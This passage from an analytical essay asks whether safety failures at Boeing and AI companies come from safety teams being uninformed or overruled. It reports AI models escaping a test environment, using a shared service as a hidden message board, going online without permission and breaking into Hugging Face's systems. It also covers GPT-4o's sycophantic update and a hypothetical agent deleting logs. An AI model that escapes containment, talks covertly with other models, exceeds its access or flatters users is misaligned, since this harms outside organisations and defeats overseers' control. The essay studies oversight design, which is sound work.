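
Missing information and poor judgement are hard to separate in this case. An FAA engineer who read that MCAS was an addition to a familiar system had little reason to examine it closely, but somebody who had watched the simulator tests might have known to. A distant safety team could make similar mistakes about the invented launch. It might read "log missing" in a test report and assume a storage fault, or be alarmed by a model that was only deleting temporary files, as the engineers had asked. If such errors reduced the share of problems it judged correctly from 90 to 70 per cent, an embedded team in the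 earlier example would need to get only about 47 per cent right to do better.

Distance from Boeing didn't prevent capture either. The House Committee found several cases in which senior FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a survey that ran from October 2019 to February 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the FAA's certification service believed that outside pressure, including from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of staff in the wider safety organisation responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to take part. But the Senate Commerce Committee also found that, after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the regulator was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again.

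A separate employer and salary therefore offer limited protection if the reviewers' own leaders share the company's priorities. The head of an AI company's central safety team might never have met the product engineers and still be anxious to please the chief executive.

### Staying close without being captured

One compromise is to keep reviewers among the engineers but have the central safety team manage them. The safety team would hire the reviewers, set their pay and decide on their promotions, and the reviewers would still attend the product team's meetings.

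Boeing's later reforms come fairly close to this. After the crashes, Congress strengthened the FAA's authority over the company's representatives, and Boeing restructured how it managed them. An FAA Expert Panel reviewed the results, drawing on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of documents. According to The Air Current, the panel credited the restructuring with reducing the opportunities for interference. But some interviewees, including representatives, still doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Remarks from a hearing that April, published by Senator Cantwell's office (2024), also acknowledge the improvement but call the continuing interference "unacceptable".

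So separate management seems to have helped without solving the problem. It is less clear whether the representatives' decisions improved. The FAA has since regained some confidence in Boeing. In July 2026, after an eight-month review, it let the company resume issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). Issuing these certificates is a smaller responsibility than approving a new design, because each one covers a single aircraft. In November, Focal News reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general had begun to examine how well the FAA supervises manufacturers (*FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

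Another safeguard is a rule that the specialist report every serious concern directly to the central safety team, including those her colleagues had explained away. A rule like this would probably have brought the 2016 warning about repeated activation to the FAA. But the safety team would need enough staff to read and answer the reports. Boeing's managers became intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA partly because the regulator wanted its experts to receive fewer inquiries. An understaffed safety team might soon want a similar filter.

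A company can deal with people's reluctance to reopen their own advice by giving the final decision to someone who gave no advice. Similarly, professional standards forbid internal auditors to evaluate controls they designed. The second reviewer would need to start well before the last week to have time to understand the model.

Regular rotation might weaken both friendships and attachment to old advice, because a successor would look at each decision afresh. But the health physicist who could tell from people's tense faces when mistakes were likely had been doing the job for 40 years, and a specialist who moved every twelve months would never get to know a product team that well. Neither the bank studies nor the Boeing investigations tested rotation.

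An AI company could test for capture itself by giving a sample of old cases to reviewers from other product teams, with the same evidence and all names removed, and comparing their ratings with those of the embedded staff. If the embedded staff were more lenient, they might have been captured or might have understood the model better, so the company would also have to check what happened after each launch.

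## In AI companies, was the safety team uninformed or overruled?

If enforcement makes product teams secretive, some AI launches should have gone wrong because a safety team never heard about a danger. There is at least one fairly clear public example. In most of the other known cases, the people in charge went ahead despite a warning, or staff saw signs of a problem and underestimated them. Nearly all the evidence comes from journalists' unnamed sources, former employees or the companies themselves.

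### Microsoft's test in India

In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. Late that year, Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, said colleagues told him that the test used an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board hadn't approved it. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely. Roose (2024) published these claims in the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, then acknowledged that it had and that the safety board had not reviewed it.

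OpenAI's executives hadn't told its directors about the test either. Hagey (2025), in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, writes that one director was leaving a six-hour board meeting, at which executives hadn't mentioned the test, and heard about it from an employee in a hallway.

The information was withheld from a reviewer whose approval the companies were supposed to obtain, which makes this the best public case for the view that product teams avoid people who can enforce safety rules. The basic facts are unusually solid because Microsoft confirmed them against its own interest. But no public account explains why Microsoft skipped the review. Its staff may have feared a refusal, assumed that a small test didn't count as a release, or been in a hurry. Only fear of a refusal would support that view. Kokotajlo also said that once the safety board knew,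 it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely. If so, telling the board earlier might not have changed the outcome.

### Google's reviewers and Bard

In March 2023, two Google employees who reviewed AI products recommended against launching the chatbot Bard because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Weise, 2023) reports that the director of their group then removed the recommendation from their assessment and played down the risks. The director told the reporters that reviewers weren't supposed to advise on whether to launch an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks. Google released Bard that month and described it as a limited experiment.

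The reviewers knew about the danger and were overruled, but their own director, not the product team, changed their assessment. Any executive who read only the edited version would have seen a weaker warning than the reviewers wrote. Information can therefore be lost between a safety team and executives, as well as before it reaches the team, and friendlier relations with engineers would not have helped here. The account relies on unnamed sources, but the director confirmed making changes and disputed only what they amounted to.

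### Two versions of GPT-4o

In 2024, an unnamed OpenAI employee told The Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," the employee added, in a quotation reproduced by the website Techyes. OpenAI told the Post that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. If the employee was right, the launch date left too little time to gather some of the information about the model's safety. One anonymous source is weak evidence for that, and no known harm followed from the shortened tests.

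The second dispute is better documented because OpenAI described its own mistake. On 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable, even towards people with harmful ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

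The testers shared their doubts before the launch, and the people who made the decision heard them. But the testers hadn't named flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, so the flattery also went partly unexamined. The testers were like the engineer in the invented launch, who suspects that the standard tests are too easy. She could tell the safety team and still be overruled because the test results were reassuring. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative, which gives doubts more weight once somebody has voiced them.

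OpenAI's explanation is credible on its main point because the company was admitting something against its own interest. The explanation leaves out how strongly the testers objected and whether any of them belonged to a safety team.

### Meta's automated reviews

Meta's plans for product reviews could affect what reviewers hear, though they don't involve a known accident. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported, from internal documents obtained by the American public broadcaster NPR, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Under the old system, human reviewers had to approve changes before they reached users.

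Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using human experts for new and complicated issues. But according to the documents, the company was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. The documents described a plan, so they can't show how the system has worked since.

An automated reviewer relies heavily on the product team's description of its own product. If the engineer in the invented launch honestly thought the deleted logs were a glitch, she would leave them off the form. A human reviewer might have noticed her hesitation and asked another question. The likely failure here is that nobody examines the information, which could happen even if engineers had no fear of the reviewer.

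### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The fullest account of who knew what is about the security incident at Hugging Face, which led OpenAI to slow its work in August 2026. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated computing environment during tests of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report lists several points at which staff had noticed something wrong.

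| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw a model using a shared software service as a message board, and models going online without permission | Leaders in charge of incidents still didn't know about the message board in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to models in a hacking test that were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
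| 5 July | Responders looking into an outage found that models had taken control of the shared service | OpenAI took it offline, replaced it and fixed some weaknesses |
| 7 July | | Hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | | Models broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI found suspicious activity and linked it to Hugging Face | It told Hugging Face and began to contain the problem |

At least two groups of staff had seen the message board before 5 July, but the people responsible for responding to incidents didn't know that it existed or why it mattered. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone hid it from them. The decision on 27 June, by contrast, was a failure of judgement, because the responders had the facts and thought they could let the test run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company conceded that, in hindsight,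 some early signs could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI's remedies fit this diagnosis. The company is writing rules on which model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response and who may pause a test. After a serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This would reverse the burden of proof from June, when responders seem to have needed a reason to stop the test. The Columbia investigators wanted a similar change at NASA.

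A month later, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) gave a rather different account. It reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident because they were worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a passage in which the workers say OpenAI added no security measures in response.

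This was a case of overruling, and it probably mattered. OpenAI estimates in its technical report that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. The two employees had complained about monitoring, and if executives had made it a priority in the spring, a similar system might have prevented the break-in.

The evidence for the warning is fairly good, because the reporters saw the emails. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from unnamed workers. It is unclear how specific the emails were and whether their writers belonged to a safety team. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* summarises an earlier Financial Times report based on more than half a dozen sources. Some of them said that OpenAI had been warned that its training methods could lead to such an incident.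 The two newspapers may have spoken to some of the same people.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for concerns and has slowed some of its development, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times story. According to employees cited in the same summary, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily security decisions.

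Both accounts can be true, since one warning can reach executives in spring and another can get lost in June. Each account also suits the people who gave it. A company would rather admit to poor coordination than to a decision to put the schedule first, while employees whose advice executives rejected have reason to stress that decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's report gives essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the staff on call in June felt free to stop a test that executives wanted finished.

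### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which examined the incident from outside. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny wrongdoing and say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They say staff were making up the rules for the investigation as they went along. They argue that if conduct that was normal one month can lead to dismissal the next, nobody knows what is allowed. Aviation's "just culture" tries to prevent this uncertainty.

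Wang's case is the most relevant to reporting. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email so that she could recruit staff. According to the letter, she asked for the access to end, the IT department failed to remove it, and she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Wang's claim that the company cited her access to the email as the reason for firing her. If her account is complete, other employees might conclude that admitting a mistake is dangerous.

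OpenAI disputes this account. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, and it didn't connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Korbak says the company told him in person, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies abandoning its safety commitments. The company has published no specifics, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

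Even by the former employees' account, the safety team was neither uninformed nor overruled about a launch. The case could show that fear of punishment makes people talk less, since the letter describes this effect among their former colleagues. But the letter's writers no longer worked at OpenAI, had a strong interest in how people saw their dismissal, and gave no count of concerns that staff had stopped raising. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about slowing frontier development, so many people there had recently been willing to disagree in public.

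OpenAI's safety structure is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks. This arrangement could help safety staff hear about problems in their own areas, but it could also make it harder for anyone to connect a message board that one team saw in May with an alert that another received in June.

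### Disagreements over releasing and training models

The disputes about unreleased models are harder to classify. For the 24 November report, Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some wanted to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

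Executives at both companies evidently know about the danger, and have written publicly about the need to slow down. Several employees nevertheless told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An executive can receive all the test results and still underestimate what they mean, as the responders did in June. It would be too early to say that anyone has overruled these employees, because the companies were still holding the models back. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

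In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former employees and two other people who know the company say Anthropic struggled at times to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre. These complaints are about priorities and culture, and they can't be traced to a particular warning or launch. Growth might still affect what information people share, since an engineer in a large company is less likely to know anyone on the safety team.

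### What staff tell researchers

Interviews and surveys can uncover everyday problems that never become news. Most available studies concern "responsible AI" staff, who work on issues such as bias, privacy and misuse. Their experience may differ from that of people who test frontier models for catastrophic risks.

For the 2025 study *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, researchers sat in on meetings and interviewed data scientists, who mostly ignored their governance team because they saw no connection between its work and theirs, not because they feared it. In a separate 2025 experiment, researchers showed 29 practitioners stories about AI failures. Concrete and surprising stories led participants to spend longer looking for possible harms and to think of a wider range of them than ordinary stories did. Showing people such stories is an easy remedy when they have information but don't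 examine it, and it requires neither a veto nor a promise of immunity.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* comes closer to describing avoidance. The product managers it describes prefer practices that need no senior approval, perhaps because they dislike gatekeepers, or just because they choose whatever is quickest. Choosing such a practice is also different from hiding a known problem from a reviewer.

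Several older studies, from before AI companies had launch reviews of the present kind, give the history:

- Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. These staff struggled to get attention in organisations built around launches and measurable targets. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues and knowledge they needed, and raising a concern could be personally risky.
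- Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about their own ethical concerns. Most of the difficulty lay in getting anything done about a concern once they had identified it. Job insecurity and company incentives limited what they could do.
- Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Companies commonly acted only under outside pressure, for example from journalists or regulators.
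- Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. Teams often learned of unfair behaviour only when customers or journalists complained, because they had no good way to look for it themselves.

These people describe being ignored, lacking influence or finding out late more often than they describe colleagues deliberately avoiding them. The reorganisations in Ali and colleagues' study show that information can be lost without anyone withholding it. The engineer may not know whom to call about the logs, for example, if her trusted contact on the safety team moves to another department.

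The samples are small, and people who agree to discuss ethics at work may have unusually strong views. Most interviewees also had little power to block anything, so their experience can't show what would have happened if they had had that power.

No published study appears to have measured how much information product staff at an AI company shared before and after a safety team gained enforcement power. A company could run such a study by giving its safety team a veto over a randomly chosen half of its product teams six months before the rest. It could then use automatic logs to count each group's test failures, and compare how many of them staff reported and how early. Engineers in the second group would know that a veto was coming, which might change their behaviour, but the study would still provide far better evidence than anything available now.

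### Why overruled staff are easier to hear

A safety specialist whose boss rejects her advice knows when and why it happened, and perhaps has an email about it. She can take this to a journalist or describe it when she resigns. A specialist who never heard about a danger has nothing to report, and may learn about it only after an accident, or never. The person who withheld the information could reveal this, but it would get him into trouble.

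This could greatly distort the public record. Suppose that product teams withhold crucial information from a safety team 50 times and executives overrule it 50 times. The team knows every time it was overruled, but it later discovers only one in five of the cases of withholding. If its members speak publicly about one in ten of the failures they know of, outsiders will hear about five cases of overruling and one of withholding. The public record could therefore show five times as many cases of overruling even if both failures were equally common. These numbers are invented, but the bias clearly runs toward overruling.

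Information that nobody looked for is even harder to see. If nobody tested a model for a certain behaviour and no accident followed, there is nothing to report. The practitioners Holstein and colleagues studied found some of these gaps only because customers complained. Customers might not complain about an agent that quietly deletes logs, because they wouldn't know the logs had existed.

Hindsight creates a different bias, which makes executives look worse. In a company with thousands of employees, somebody will have warned about almost anything that later goes wrong. Reporters look for those warnings after an accident, but they rarely write about executives who rejected a mistaken warning. The two emails at OpenAI would be more damning if executives had received only a few such messages that year than if they had received hundreds. The public doesn't know how many they received.

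The record also contains far more about some companies than others. Employees of OpenAI have left in public disputes since at least 2024. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned within about a week in February 2026. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, but much less is known about who inside those companies saw warning signs. A company with loyal or frightened staff could have a cleaner public record than one where people talk freely.

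Investigators who can read a company's files depend less on who chooses to speak. The House investigation of Boeing, for example, uncovered withheld facts that might otherwise have stayed private. On a smaller scale, OpenAI's reconstruction of the Hugging Face incident found information that had not been passed on, while the journalists' sources mainly described executives who didn't listen. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident and that other states have asked it to preserve documents. If those investigations publish their findings, they may reveal some withheld information that no employee could describe.

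### Release pressure as another explanation

Some people would say that the relationship between safety teams and product teams is a side issue. On this view, leaders who want to release a model by a certain date will ignore a safety team whether it acts as a friendly adviser or a stern enforcer, and product staff will follow their leaders' example.

Commercial pressure would explain much of the record. OpenAI's executives mentioned the release schedule when they answered the two employees. Google launched Bard while racing to catch up with ChatGPT, and the Washington Post's source said that OpenAI had planned a party before it finished testing. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI's chief executive,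 Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Nobody in these cases seems to have ignored a safety team because of how the team treated product staff.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, makes a broader version of the argument. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) describes an essay he published on leaving the company. Robinson thinks OpenAI succeeded through trial and error, by releasing products, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as models become more capable. If he is right, the company would still cause some harm even if its safety team had perfect information from every engineer, because it relies on learning from mistakes after release. OpenAI replied that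 it continues to improve its safety measures.

Release pressure explains less well why information got lost within OpenAI in May and June. The company's account of the on-call staff's decision doesn't mention a deadline, and the staff may simply not have understood what they were looking at. Unfamiliar behaviour by a new model would be hard to interpret even in a company with no competitors. Release pressure also explains little about Meta's questionnaires, unless the company automated its reviews mainly to launch faster.

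Pressure and enforcement may also combine to discourage reporting, since a product team has more reason to hide a problem from an enforcer when a delay would do more harm. Suppose again that reporting the deleted logs makes a postponement 50 percentage points more likely, and that the safety team's help is worth a week of work to the product team. In a quiet month, a postponement might be equivalent to losing one week of work. The expected loss from reporting is then half a week, so the product team gains by reporting. If the sales department has promised the date to a customer, a postponement might be equivalent to losing four weeks. The expected loss rises to two weeks, and the product team does better by staying silent, even though the safety team has the same powers and manners as in the quiet month.

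An adviser without a veto would escape only some of this effect. If executives sometimes follow her advice, telling her about the logs still makes a delay more likely. If they never follow it, engineers can safely tell her everything, but she can't stop a launch. When leaders accept delays more readily, engineers have less reason to hide problems and safety staff have a better chance of winning an argument.

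Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. If the companies are sincere, product staff should expect a postponement to hurt them less and become more willing to report bad results, even where safety rules have become stricter. If they report less instead, that would be some evidence that enforcement itself is the problem. This would be difficult to test at OpenAI, which tightened its rules, slowed its releases, reorganised its safety work and dismissed three safety employees within a few months. Any of these could have caused a change in what its engineers report.
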